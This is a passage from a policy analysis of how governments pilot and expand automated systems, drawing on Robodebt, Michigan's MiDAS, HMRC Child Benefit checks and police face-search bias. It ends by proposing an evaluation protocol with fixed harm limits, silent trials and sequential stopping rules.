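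The department began testing in 2015. O'Brien and Chen (2024) report in *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* that averaging produced errors in 95% of the pilot cases, mostly by overstating debts. The department still launched the online system in September 2016. The later Royal Commission found that, before Robodebt, officers examined each file and could require employers to provide information. Under Robodebt, according to the commission's text on the Self-Employed Australia website, recipients had to disprove the department's figure or the system would automatically raise a debt, possibly with a 10% penalty. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.75 billion in debts.

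An officer who rang the employer could have used an average as a sign that something needed checking. Once the officers were gone, the department used the average itself to set the debt. But the main failure was that the department went ahead after a test had shown that the method didn't work.

Michigan's unemployment agency doesn't seem to have published any pilot of MiDAS, the system it introduced in October 2013 to process claims and detect fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' weekly declarations with employers' quarterly wage reports, and could spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks, which creates the same false discrepancies as averaging did in Australia. It sent the claimant a questionnaire and could issue a finding of fraud if the answers were missing or unsatisfactory. Until August 2015, it could do this without an employee reviewing the case. Claimants faced penalties of up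 to four times the supposed overpayment.

When the agency later reviewed its fraud findings, about 85% of the roughly 40,000 that the software had made alone turned out to be wrong, as did 44% of the approximately 22,600 that involved staff. An earlier review of some 22,000 automatic findings had put the error rate at 93%. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't precisely measure their effect. The results suggest that staff involvement prevented many false accusations, but that a process involving staff can still be wrong almost half the time.

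| System | What came first | Human check removed | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child Benefit | Pilot with 4,183 matches | Employment check before suspension | 59% of suspended claimants accepted as eligible |
| Robodebt | Pilot from 2015 | Officers' enquiries before raising a debt | Errors in 95% of pilot cases |
| MiDAS | No published pilot | Review before a finding of fraud | About 85% of automatic findings wrong |

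### When a supplier replaces the model

HMRC could at least have kept its process the same. A department that rents a language model from a supplier may not have that choice. It can usually stay on one version for a while, but suppliers commonly retire a version within a year or two of releasing it, and the department then has to move to a new one.

A model's behaviour can change between versions that share a name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy on the same set of questions about whether numbers were prime fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version. This was partly because the June version was less inclined to follow an instruction to work through the problem step by step. Those models are now obsolete and their successors are far better at mathematics, but a government tool also depends on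 instructions written for a particular version, and a new version may follow them differently.

The Home Office piloted its asylum summary tool in 2024 and put it into operation in April 2026. That month, a minister was still citing the pilot's 9% rejection rate. If the department has replaced the model since the pilot, that rate applies to a model no longer in use. The current rate may well be lower because newer models handle long documents much better, though staff who see fewer mistakes may check less carefully.

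A lower overall error rate can also hide new mistakes. Suppose the old version produces flawed summaries for 27 of 300 transcripts, and the new version for only 18. If eight transcripts have flawed summaries in both versions, the new version has fixed 19 summaries and introduced flaws in ten that were fine before. Those ten might all involve applicants who gave evidence through an interpreter, and the overall error rate would not show this.

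Comparing two versions takes fewer transcripts if both summarise the same ones. Detecting a rise in flawed summaries from 9% to 12% would take about 1,600 transcripts per version if each version summarised different ones. If both summarise the same transcripts, and the new version introduces flaws in 5% of summaries and removes them from 2%, about 600 are enough. Reading 600 transcripts would still take one specialist about 20 weeks. However, the specialist can list the important facts in each transcript while reading it, then check summaries from every later version against those lists much more quickly.

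### Why results can shrink even if nothing changes

Some of the difference between pilot and rollout results would appear even if the department changed nothing. In *What Can We Learn from Experiments?* (2017), the economists Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind attributed smaller effects at scale to weak statistical inference, unrepresentative participants and unrepresentative conditions.

The statistical problem arises because officials tend to expand whichever pilot did best. Suppose a government pilots 20 tools that each really save ten minutes per case, and chance typically moves each pilot's estimate up or down by about five minutes. The best of the 20 will appear to save about 19 minutes. After rollout, the saving will seem to have halved, although the tool has not changed. Repeating the pilot before expanding would reveal most of the exaggeration, because the same tool is unlikely to get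 such a high estimate twice.

Unrepresentative conditions, the economists' concern, are a much better explanation for the Child Benefit results than luck. HMRC ran the pilot with experienced staff and couldn't find enough of them for the rollout, which is a predictable problem when a programme depends on skilled people. With 4,183 matches from a random sample of claimants, chance would move the 54% by only a point or two.

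### Which changes need a new test

Departments change their systems constantly, and repeating the whole pilot each time would be impractical. Many changes need only a short test or a calculation from existing records.

| Change | What to do before it affects people |
|---|---|
| Removing a check | Count the pilot cases that only this check stopped |
| Moving the threshold | Recalculate the errors from stored scores, including cases the system didn't flag |
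| Using new data or a longer period | Run the match again on closed cases with known outcomes |
| Replacing or retraining the model | Run both versions on the same cases |
| Using new staff or increasing caseloads | Plant errors and measure how many staff catch |
| Changing a letter or form | Try it on a few dozen claimants and see who can't complete it |
| Taking action earlier or making it harsher | Run a new small pilot, because old records can't show the effect |

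Participants in the May 2025 workshop could have estimated the effect of dropping the PAYE check in a few minutes. The check had removed 527 of 4,183 matches, or one in eight. At that rate, a rollout of 23,794 matches without the check would suspend payments to about 3,000 additional people who appeared to have jobs in Britain. Someone would then have had to decide whether saving staff time justified these suspensions, or whether to delay the rollout until experienced staff arrived. HMRC trained the new staff to do a simplified version of the check by the end of October.

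Several small changes can add up to a large one. If a department accepts any change that raises errors by less than 10%, five such changes could together raise them by about 60%. It should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally piloted, as well as with the previous one. To do this, it needs a record of the model, data, threshold, staff guidance and letters in use on each date. The record would also help it notice unintended changes, like the longer travel period.

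A strict rule that every change must be tested first could delay urgent repairs. HMRC hadn't tested the idea of letting claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone, but waiting for a test would have left thousands of families without money. A department can reasonably make a change first and test it afterwards if the change mainly protects people. Meaning to help claimants isn't enough, though, since HMRC also meant the 73 questions to identify people who were entitled to the benefit. After the emergency, HMRC could have asked a random 300 of the people it had cleared by telephone for the usual documents while it continued their payments. This would have given it a rough estimate of how many ineligible people it had cleared.

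## How pilot results affect the decision to expand

Even when an evaluation finds a fault in the system that officials plan to roll out, somebody has to act on it. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after an inconclusive result, and Essex Police paused its cameras for seven months. HMRC expanded its Child Benefit checks although the pilot had stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families.

If nobody decides in advance what result a system must reach before it can expand, officials can more easily set aside a bad result because they can choose afterwards which results matter. Suppose a department tests a useless tool on five independent measures, each with a one-in-five chance of looking good by luck. There is a 67% chance that at least one will look good, and officials could announce that result alone. Similarly, if nobody has set a limit on wrongful stops, officials can call any number acceptable.

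Who evaluates a pilot also matters. Often the team that runs it does, and even honest people who have worked on a tool for two years tend to believe the excuses for its failures.

A department that has already announced an expansion also has more to lose by stopping. The Home Office was still consulting the public on a law to govern facial recognition when it said in January 2026 that it would pay for 40 more live facial recognition vans, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. That November, the Home Office cited 173 arrests from the Croydon pilot and a 10.5% year-on-year fall in crime in the area (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). It gave no figure for similar areas without cameras, where crime may also have fallen.

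If officials publish late or leave out awkward findings, outsiders can't object in time. The case of a face search tool that British police use nationally shows all of these weaknesses except a premature announcement.

### A biased search tool in national use

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in police custody. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV, can search the database for similar faces. The software scores each comparison and returns the closest candidates above a threshold. Police have had this tool for over a decade, so it was not a pilot, but testing it raised the same question as a pilot would about whether to expand, change or stop it.

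The police were also about to use the system much more. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says the department commissioned independent tests in winter 2023, alongside work to "significantly increase" searching. By December 2025, police were making about 25,000 searches a month, roughly four times the monthly average between 2018 and 2024, when they made just over half a million in total.

The test described in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 recruits and about 180,000 custody images. In 3,914 searches, the recruit had no photograph in the database, so any match was a false positive. In another 3,513 searches, the recruit had one, and the laboratory counted how often the software found it.

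| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white recruits, 4.0% for Asian recruits and 5.5% for Black recruits. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so almost all the false positives among Black recruits came from searches for women.

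The false positive rate was certainly higher for Black women than for white women, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The standard error of the rate for white women equals the rate itself, which suggests that a single recruit accounted for all the false positives in that group. The ratio of nearly 100 to one between the two groups is therefore unreliable. But the 95% interval for Black women runs from about 5% to 15%, far above any plausible rate for white women.

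These percentages don't describe real searches either. The national database is more than 100 times larger than the test database, so it contains more lookalikes and would produce more false matches at the same threshold. Blurred CCTV images may reduce false matches if they score lower against every photograph.

The people at risk are those whose custody photographs the software wrongly returns, not the person in the CCTV image. The laboratory correctly pointed out that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the algorithm's bias does, but its own figures show that the bias is still large. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, Black women would be about 1% of the people police searched for but 9% of the wrong people ranked first at a threshold of 0.70. The test database held equal numbers of images from each group, so the real figure is probably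 below 9%.

### The stricter threshold that lasted a month

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. In its documents, the council accepted that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but cited a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

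At the stricter setting, 42 of every 100 searches no longer returned anyone. That is a real drawback for investigators, but it doesn't show how many useful leads they lost. If the right person had been among the candidates in 35 of those 42 searches, the stricter setting was seriously damaging investigations, but if that was true of only five, it was mostly sparing officers the work of ruling out strangers. Police could have found out by repeating searches at both settings for closed cases in which they had identified the suspect by other means.

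In laboratory tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut false positives among Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, and the facial recognition software still found 97.4% of the people it should have. But the recruits' photographs were mostly clear, so these results don't show how many correct matches the higher threshold would lose when the image is poor. The loss is probably much larger.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. However, the Home Office said that at the operational setting the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. The Home Office described this as a bias in "a limited set of circumstances".

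Some evidence also suggests that police have not restored the stricter setting. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, says that 74% of police searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. That is far above 14%, though the two figures are comparable only if the police inspectorate, which supplied the 74% figure, counted matches as the council did.

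The main defence is that people check every result. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer reviews the match and must look for other evidence before acting. This is a serious argument, because someone wrongly matched may never know about it if the operator rejects the match. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police had questioned by mistake. The police also reissued their training and guidance after the test.

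The inspectorate later tested this defence at the Home Office's request, and its November 2026 report weakened the defence. *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some did not make enough further enquiries before acting. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. As far as anyone can tell, the safeguard works in most cases, but the police had reversed the stricter threshold two years before inspectors checked.

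### Who could have insisted on a change

Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) reproduces a written answer in which Home Office minister Sarah Jones said that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the council. The Home Office issues no guidance on it. The people who wanted more leads therefore also controlled the threshold, which determined how many innocent people appeared in the results.

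The test had no pass mark to constrain police forces. The laboratory considered a system equitable if it showed no difference between groups, or if the difference was statistically insignificant or inconsequential for the people affected. It did not say how large a difference would be consequential. If the Home Office had set a maximum false positive rate for any group before the test, forces could still have argued that 14% was too few leads, but they would have had to argue openly for a higher limit.

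Outsiders couldn't press for a change because they didn't know about the problem. The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025, about 15 months after police chiefs learned of them. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents elected commissioners, said it seemed clear that police had been using the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

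The Home Office deserves some credit for commissioning the test, publishing detailed results and asking for the inspection. It also chose a replacement algorithm, made by IDEMIA, which a companion Home Office *Summary* (2025) describes as highly accurate at settings with no significant variation between groups. Updating the existing software may have been a quicker partial remedy. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using an old version of their supplier's software, and that the supplier had since replaced its face-finding technology. Finding out whether the newer version was less biased would have required another test.

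The department originally expected the replacement to be in use in 2026. In March of that year, Jones said that police would test it in the field and that an evaluation would inform the decision on rollout. The government had already committed £26 million to the new national system. In November the Home Office said that forces could roll it out "from next year" and called it "without bias", citing the independent test but no field results. Police will therefore probably keep using the old algorithm until at least 2027. Committing money early is easier to defend here than for an untried tool, because delay keeps a biased one in use. But "without bias" overstates the laboratory finding, which was that the differences were not significant at certain settings.

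### A pass mark that 24 models failed

In 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research organisation, published a study of machine learning in four English local authorities. Its researchers built models to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child's case would later escalate. Each prediction applied to a point when a social worker would be deciding whether and how much to intervene.

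The researchers set the pass mark before they began the analysis. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* reports that a model had to score above 0.65 for average precision, which measures how well it ranks children at risk above the others. To calculate it, researchers rank the children from highest score to lowest. For each child who is at risk, they work out what share of the children from the top of the list down to that child are at risk, then average those shares.

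Suppose three children out of 1,000 are at risk, and a model ranks them first, fourth and tenth. The shares are 1 in 1, 2 in 4 and 3 in 10, so the average precision is

(1.0 + 0.5 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.60

This model would narrowly fail, but it would look almost perfect on another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen child at risk higher than a randomly chosen child who isn't. Here it is 0.997, because nearly all of the 997 other children are easy to rank below the children at risk.

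None of the 24 models in the study passed on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Ten scored above 0.65 on AUC, which the researchers called an "easy win" because it mostly reflected children who were not at risk. If they had chosen AUC after seeing the results, they could have reported ten successes.

Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four in five of the children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. Adding text from social workers' reports did not reliably help. For most outcomes, between 2% and 7% of children were at risk. If 50 of 1,000 children were at risk, a model with these error rates would flag 25 children, ten of them correctly, and miss 40 who were at risk.

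The organisation was not an independent judge, because it had built the models itself. The pass mark partly made up for this, because the organisation's researchers could not easily reinterpret the results. The organisation also had less at stake than a council that had already bought a system and promised savings. The pass mark was deliberately lenient, and the organisation would have wanted a higher score before anyone used a model in practice.

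Jenny Coles, then president of the Association of Directors of Children's Services, pointed out in ADCS's *Comment* that the study did not examine whether such models could ever work. The later trials in Colorado and Northampton County suggest that some scores can help social workers despite many errors. A council that sets a pass mark for prediction alone could therefore reject a tool that would improve decisions. It could avoid this by setting one pass mark for the model and another for the results when staff use it.

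### What usually stops a system

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identifies 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Most were in policing and benefits.

| When it stopped | Systems |
|---|---|
| During development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After implementation | 31 |
| Banned or suspended pre-emptively | 18 |

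Of the 40 systems that stopped after reaching a pilot or full use, only nine stopped at the pilot stage. The other 31 were already affecting the public. Media criticism played a part in 17 of those 31 cases, and a government review or legal challenge in 18.

The researchers recorded all the reasons they found for each cancellation, an average of 2.4 per system. An agency's or politicians' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 cancellations, more than any other reason. Criticism or protest from civil society groups contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19, although in nine of those 19 cases the legal action was a ban passed by a city council. Official concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination contributed to 13.

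The study has no separate category for an agency's own evaluation. Such evaluations could have prompted at most a little over half of the cancellations, and probably far fewer, because officials can also start doubting a system because of a newspaper story. The share prompted by evaluations may be higher among all cancelled systems, since the researchers relied on experts and public documents, which seldom record tools that agencies quietly drop.

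Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an external review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system they were trying out, and the review informed their decision not to adopt it. Like the Shreveport experiment, the trial produced no convincing case for expansion, but here the police acted on the result.

The Dutch police took the opposite course with their Crime Anticipation System, which predicts which 125-metre squares are likely to have burglaries and other crimes. They piloted it in several areas in 2015 and 2016 and began a national rollout in 2017. That year an evaluation by the Dutch Police Academy could not show that the system had reduced burglary. The police did not have evidence of a benefit when they expanded, whether they made the decision shortly before the evaluation or shortly after it. If the pilot had needed to show a reduction in burglaries to pass,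 they would have had to explain why they were expanding without that result.

### What the rules require

No general British law requires a department to pilot an AI system or meet a safety standard before expanding it. The UK government's evaluation guidance advises departments to list possible unintended effects at the start, describe the comparison group clearly and examine effects on different groups. It also suggests staggering a rollout and choosing at random who gets the system first, so that evaluators can compare early and late users. Its main principles do not include deciding in advance what result would stop the rollout. They recommend flexible evaluation plans, which are sensible when software keeps changing but also make it easier to change a pass mark.

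The Digital Economy Act 2017 comes closest to making pilots compulsory. It lets public bodies share personal data to tackle fraud and recover debts owed to the state, and its code of practice requires them to start with a pilot. They must submit a business case that explains how they will measure success, and a review board from outside the project advises ministers on whether the pilot should go ahead. But the rule applies only to data shared under those powers, so it could not have stopped the police face searches. A board that mainly asks whether data sharing recovers money could also approve a scheme that wrongly stops many payments.

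The White House budget office's memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring and human oversight. Agencies must stop using a system that doesn't comply. However, a pilot can be exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. The exemption makes it easier to try a tool cautiously before deploying it, but it also lets an agency run the pilot without the tests most likely to reveal harm.

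The memo's requirement to stop is stronger than any rule that applied to the British police, but the chief AI officer can waive a practice that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. This exception resembles the British police's argument. A police agency whose leads had fallen from 56% of searches to 14% would have a good chance of getting a waiver.

The European Union's AI Act regulates tests of high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on the market. A developer must submit a plan to the national authority and finish the test within six months, which can be extended once by another six. Participants must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. In law enforcement only, developers can test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, as long as the test doesn't harm participants. These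 rules would protect people during a pilot much better than most of the pilots described above did. But they don't set a minimum number of cases or a maximum error rate for the rollout that follows.

The EU AI Act's main obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027. Even in full force, the Act would probably not have stopped the Dutch rollout. It bans using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, but the Crime Anticipation System scores places rather than people.

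Officials use the Australian government's AI impact assessment tool, a questionnaire, to rate a project's risks and describe how they will control them. One useful question is whether they have run a pilot or plan to, but the officials behind Robodebt could truthfully have answered yes even though their pilot had errors in 95% of cases. Questions about what the pilot found and who outside the project had read the results would be harder to answer comfortably.

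The Equality Act 2010 already required British police, like other public bodies, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its live facial recognition software was biased. Somebody could have brought a similar case over face searches of the national database, and the council's decision to reverse the stricter threshold would have been important evidence. But hardly anyone outside the police and the Home Office knew about that decision until December 2025.

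The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases, the body could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. The government also plans to make clear that police must have the technology rigorously and independently tested for bias. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would judge whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough resources. On 17 November he was still waiting for the bill to go before Parliament.

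A duty to test for bias would have changed little for the national database, because the Home Office had already commissioned a good test. The power to seek an injunction could have helped, provided the police had to send the new body their results and any decision to loosen a safeguard. Without that requirement, the body might have learned of the bias only when the ICO did, more than a year after the police chiefs did.

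## A protocol that could catch these failures

A department could combine good evaluation methods from several of the cases above in one protocol. Amsterdam tried its fraud model on real applications before letting it affect anyone, Essex Police had its cameras tested with actors, and HMRC capped the number of new cases in its second Child Benefit rollout. The protocol could follow the example of medicine, where researchers usually test a new drug on a few people, then on many, and keep watching for side effects after approval.

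| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List harms | Complaints, and the knowledge of staff and claimants' advisers | Each harm and who would suffer it | Harm nobody thought to measure |
| 2. Fix limits | The list and current error rates | A measure and a tolerable rate for each harm | Officials excusing a bad result afterwards |
| 3. Seeded tests | Closed cases with known answers | Error rates by group | Faults in the method itself |
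| 4. Shadow run | New cases, with the output hidden | Misses, wrong flags and a comparison with current practice | Faults that appear only on new data |
| 5. Live pilot | New cases, half of them assigned to the system at random | Harms and benefits compared with current practice | Problems in how staff and claimants respond |
| 6. Staged expansion | More offices, in random order | A decision to continue or halt at each stage | Rarer harms and the strain of a larger caseload |
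| 7. Retests | Each new version | A comparison with the version piloted | Changes that make the pilot's results obsolete |
| 8. Publication | Plans, results and decisions | A public record | Findings that officials hide or ignore |

To see how the steps fit together, suppose the hypothetical benefit program has 40 offices and receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 5% are incorrect. Caseworkers currently choose 1,000 claims a month to investigate. They find 200 incorrect ones and wrongly stop the payments of 20 honest claimants. The agency is considering choosing claims with the risk score from earlier instead, which flags 80% of incorrect claims and 10% of correct ones, or 1,350 claims a month. Staff would still investigate each flagged claim before stopping a payment.

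### Deciding what would count as failure

The agency starts by asking caseworkers, welfare advisers and claimants how the score could hurt people. The UK government's evaluation guidance suggests a "pre-mortem", in which participants assume that a project has failed and suggest why. In the example, an adviser points out that the fraud score might flag self-employed people because their earnings are irregular. A meeting like this costs very little, and Advice NI could have used one to warn HMRC about the Dublin flights.

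The agency then chooses a measure and a limit for each harm:

| Harm | Who would suffer it | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment wrongly stopped | Honest claimants | Wrong stops as a share of flagged claims | 1% is tolerable, 3% is unacceptable |
| Payment wrongly stopped for over four weeks | Honest claimants, especially those without savings | The same | 0.1% is tolerable, 0.3% is unacceptable |
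| Extra wrong flags | Self-employed claimants | Difference in false positive rate from other claimants | 3 percentage points |
| First payment over a week late | All claimants | Difference from current practice | 1.5 percentage points |

Specialists outside the project judge whether a stop was wrong by deciding the claim again from the full evidence. They do this within three weeks because appeals would take too long.

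A senior official has to sign the limits, and should see them as numbers of people. At full scale, a 1% rate would mean 13 or 14 wrong stops a month, fewer than the current 20. A 3% rate would mean about 40. If the agency ignores the current figure when it sets a limit, it could reject a tool that would reduce harm. It should therefore measure current practice before setting the limits, and set them before it sees any results from the score.

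Large medical trials often have an independent monitoring board, a small group of outside experts who see the results as they accumulate and can recommend ending the trial. The agency appoints a statistician, a welfare lawyer and a former claimant to its own board. The board can immediately halt new flags and any pending stops. A minister can overrule it only in a published letter that gives reasons.

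### Testing the score before it affects anyone

For the seeded test, specialists confirm that 1,200 closed claims were correct, half of them from self-employed people. The agency runs the score on 600 and keeps the other 600 secret. The score flags 75 of the 300 self-employed claimants (25%) and 30 of the 300 others (10%). Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The supplier finds that the model treats a month without earnings as a warning sign, and corrects it. On the secret claims, the corrected score flags 36 self-employed claimants and 30 others. The gap is now two percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from -3 to +7 points, so the agency can't yet say that the score meets its limit.

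The seeded test leaves out incorrect claims because the ones the agency knows about are mainly those its old methods caught. The shadow run can better measure how many incorrect claims the score misses. For two months, the score runs on all 20,000 new claims while caseworkers choose claims in the usual way, without seeing its output. Specialists then check 600 flagged and 600 unflagged claims using existing records, with no consequences for the claimants. The flagged sample includes all 270 flagged self-employed people, and the agency weights the results to account for this.

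| | Caseworkers' selection | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Claims selected | 2,000 | 2,700 |
| Incorrect claims selected | 400 | About 800 |
| Correct claims selected | 1,600 | About 1,900 |
| Incorrect claims missed | About 600 | About 200 |

The estimate of 200 missed claims is based on only seven incorrect claims that the specialists found among the 600 unflagged ones. The true number could be from about 80 to 420, so the score flags between roughly two-thirds and nine-tenths of incorrect claims. Even the lower figure is well above the caseworkers' 40%. However, using the score would also mean investigating about 150 more honest claimants a month. The false positive rate for self-employed people is now the same as for everyone else, to within about 1.6 percentage points, so the score meets that limit.

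Medical researchers call a shadow run a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a Toronto children's hospital, where a model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which ones would need surgery. In the original tests, its AUC, the ranking measure from the child protection study, was 0.90. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran it on 523 kidneys of new patients without showing doctors the predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model classified every kidney as needing surgery.

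The main cause of the failure was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. They had first suspected a difference in the patients, since the new ones were younger and more of them had problems with the right kidney, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. After fixing the format problem, they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where its AUC reached 0.91. A test on old images could not have revealed the fault, because they were all in the same format. A fraud score could fail in a similar way if an employer's payroll software started recording dates differently.

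The second trial was weaker evidence about fairness. Kwong and colleagues reported that the model detected more than 90% of the kidneys needing surgery in every group they could assess, and they took this as support for its safety. But only six of those kidneys belonged to girls. A model that missed nearly four in ten such kidneys in girls would still have a 5% chance of detecting all six.

Hospitals need their own silent trials because a model that works in one may fail in another. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety as a major gap. Some British hospitals have begun to collect this evidence. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that NHS evaluators first ran the software with its output hidden from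 radiologists, then used the results to choose settings and prepare the safety documents.

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* that silent evaluation was "methodologically variable and not yet standardised". They searched four databases for studies of how medical AI performs after development, and only 18 met their criteria. Only a few of those involved a silent phase, and the review left out unpublished hospital reports, so it can't show how typical the weaknesses are. But a department that copies the method can't assume an agreed standard exists for the number of cases, the length of the run or who checks the answers, so it has to set these itself, as the agency does here.

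### The live pilot

A shadow run can't show what people do with the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* argues that silent use of software that examines tissue samples can measure its accuracy and technical reliability, but can't directly establish whether it saves pathologists any work. In the benefit program, a shadow run can't show whether staff will clear honest claimants or whether claimants will understand the letters.

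For the live pilot, the agency chooses 12 offices at random. Over three months these offices receive 9,000 claims, and a computer randomly assigns each one to the score or to the caseworkers' selection. The score flags about 610 of its 4,500 claims, and caseworkers choose 450 of theirs. Investigators don't know which method picked a claim. The agency also plants some errors to measure how well staff catch them.

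With 4,500 claims per group, the pilot is large enough to test whether the difference in late first payments stays within the limit of 1.5 percentage points. If 5% are late in both groups, the 90% interval for the difference extends to only about 0.8 points. The pilot would also reliably show that the score finds more incorrect claims than caseworkers do, since the score should find about 180 and the caseworkers about 90.

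Medical guidelines are less strict about comparisons at this stage. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist for small studies in which AI first influences patients' care. More than 150 experts from 18 countries helped write it. It covers safety and how staff interact with the tool, and compares such studies to the early phases of drug trials. A comparison group is optional, partly because these studies are usually too small to show whether a tool improves care. Omitting one makes sense if a large trial follows, but a government pilot is often the last study before rollout, so there would be no later chance to include one.

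Vasey and colleagues also accept that researchers may improve a tool during an early study if they do so safely and report the changes. The agency can make such changes during the shadow run, but once the live pilot starts, it should change the tool only for urgent repairs. Otherwise, it won't know which version produced the results.

A randomised pilot can still mislead if the evaluators use the wrong denominator. An annex to the UK government's evaluation guidance describes an imaginary trial of a fraud flag for grant applications, with about 20,000 applications in each group. Officers with the tool reject 10% of applications, and those without it reject 5%. In both groups, the same share of rejected applicants appeal and the same share of appeals succeed, so successful appeals as a share of all applications are twice as high with the tool. The government still concludes that the extra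 rejections "did not come at the cost of rejecting more legitimate applications".

That doesn't follow. If 8% of rejected applicants in each group win on appeal, that is 80 of the 1,000 people rejected without the tool and 160 of the 2,000 rejected with it. The tool has doubled the number of people known to have been wrongly rejected, although the *share* of rejections overturned is the same. The guidance asked whether the tool increased the proportion of applications that officers wrongly rejected, and on these figures it probably did. The grant scheme might still be better off, since the tool would probably also have stopped many ineligible payments. But an evaluator who followed this example would have reported no additional harm.

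### A running score for wrong stops

If the agency counted wrong stops only at the end of the pilot, a bad tool would harm more people in the meantime. Running an ordinary significance test every few weeks would create too many chances for a false alarm. With five tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is about 14%.

Sequential testing lets the agency check the results after every case without this problem. The method dates from the 1940s, when the statistician Abraham Wald developed it for quality control in manufacturing. It uses a running score that starts at zero and changes with each flagged claim, depending on how well the result fits the unacceptable rate compared with the tolerable one. With a tolerable rate of 1% and an unacceptable rate of 3%, the changes are

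harmful case: ln(0.03 ÷ 0.01) = +1.10

harmless case: ln(0.97 ÷ 0.99) = −0.02

A wrong stop is three times as likely at a true rate of 3% as at 1%, so it raises the running score a lot. A harmless case is almost equally likely at either rate, so it lowers the score only slightly. About 54 harmless cases cancel out one wrong stop.

The agency also chooses how often it is willing to be wrong. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of halting a tool whose true rate is 1%, and a 20% chance of passing one whose true rate is 3%. The two boundaries are then

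halt: ln(0.80 ÷ 0.05) = 2.77

continue to the next stage: ln(0.20 ÷ 0.95) = −1.56

The pilot continues while the running score is between the two thresholds. This is a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance that halts or reverses a pilot or rollout when it is met. If every case is harmless, the score reaches −1.56 after 77 cases, since each one subtracts 0.0204 before rounding.

In the worked example, the 41st flagged claim leads to a wrong stop:

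| Flagged claims so far | What has happened | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | No wrong stops | −0.82 |
| 41 | First wrong stop | 0.28 |
| 132 | Another 91 harmless cases | −1.57, so continue |

Further wrong stops at the 55th, 62nd and 79th claims would have raised the running score to 2.86, and the board would have halted the pilot. The board would also have halted it after three wrong stops within the first 28 claims.

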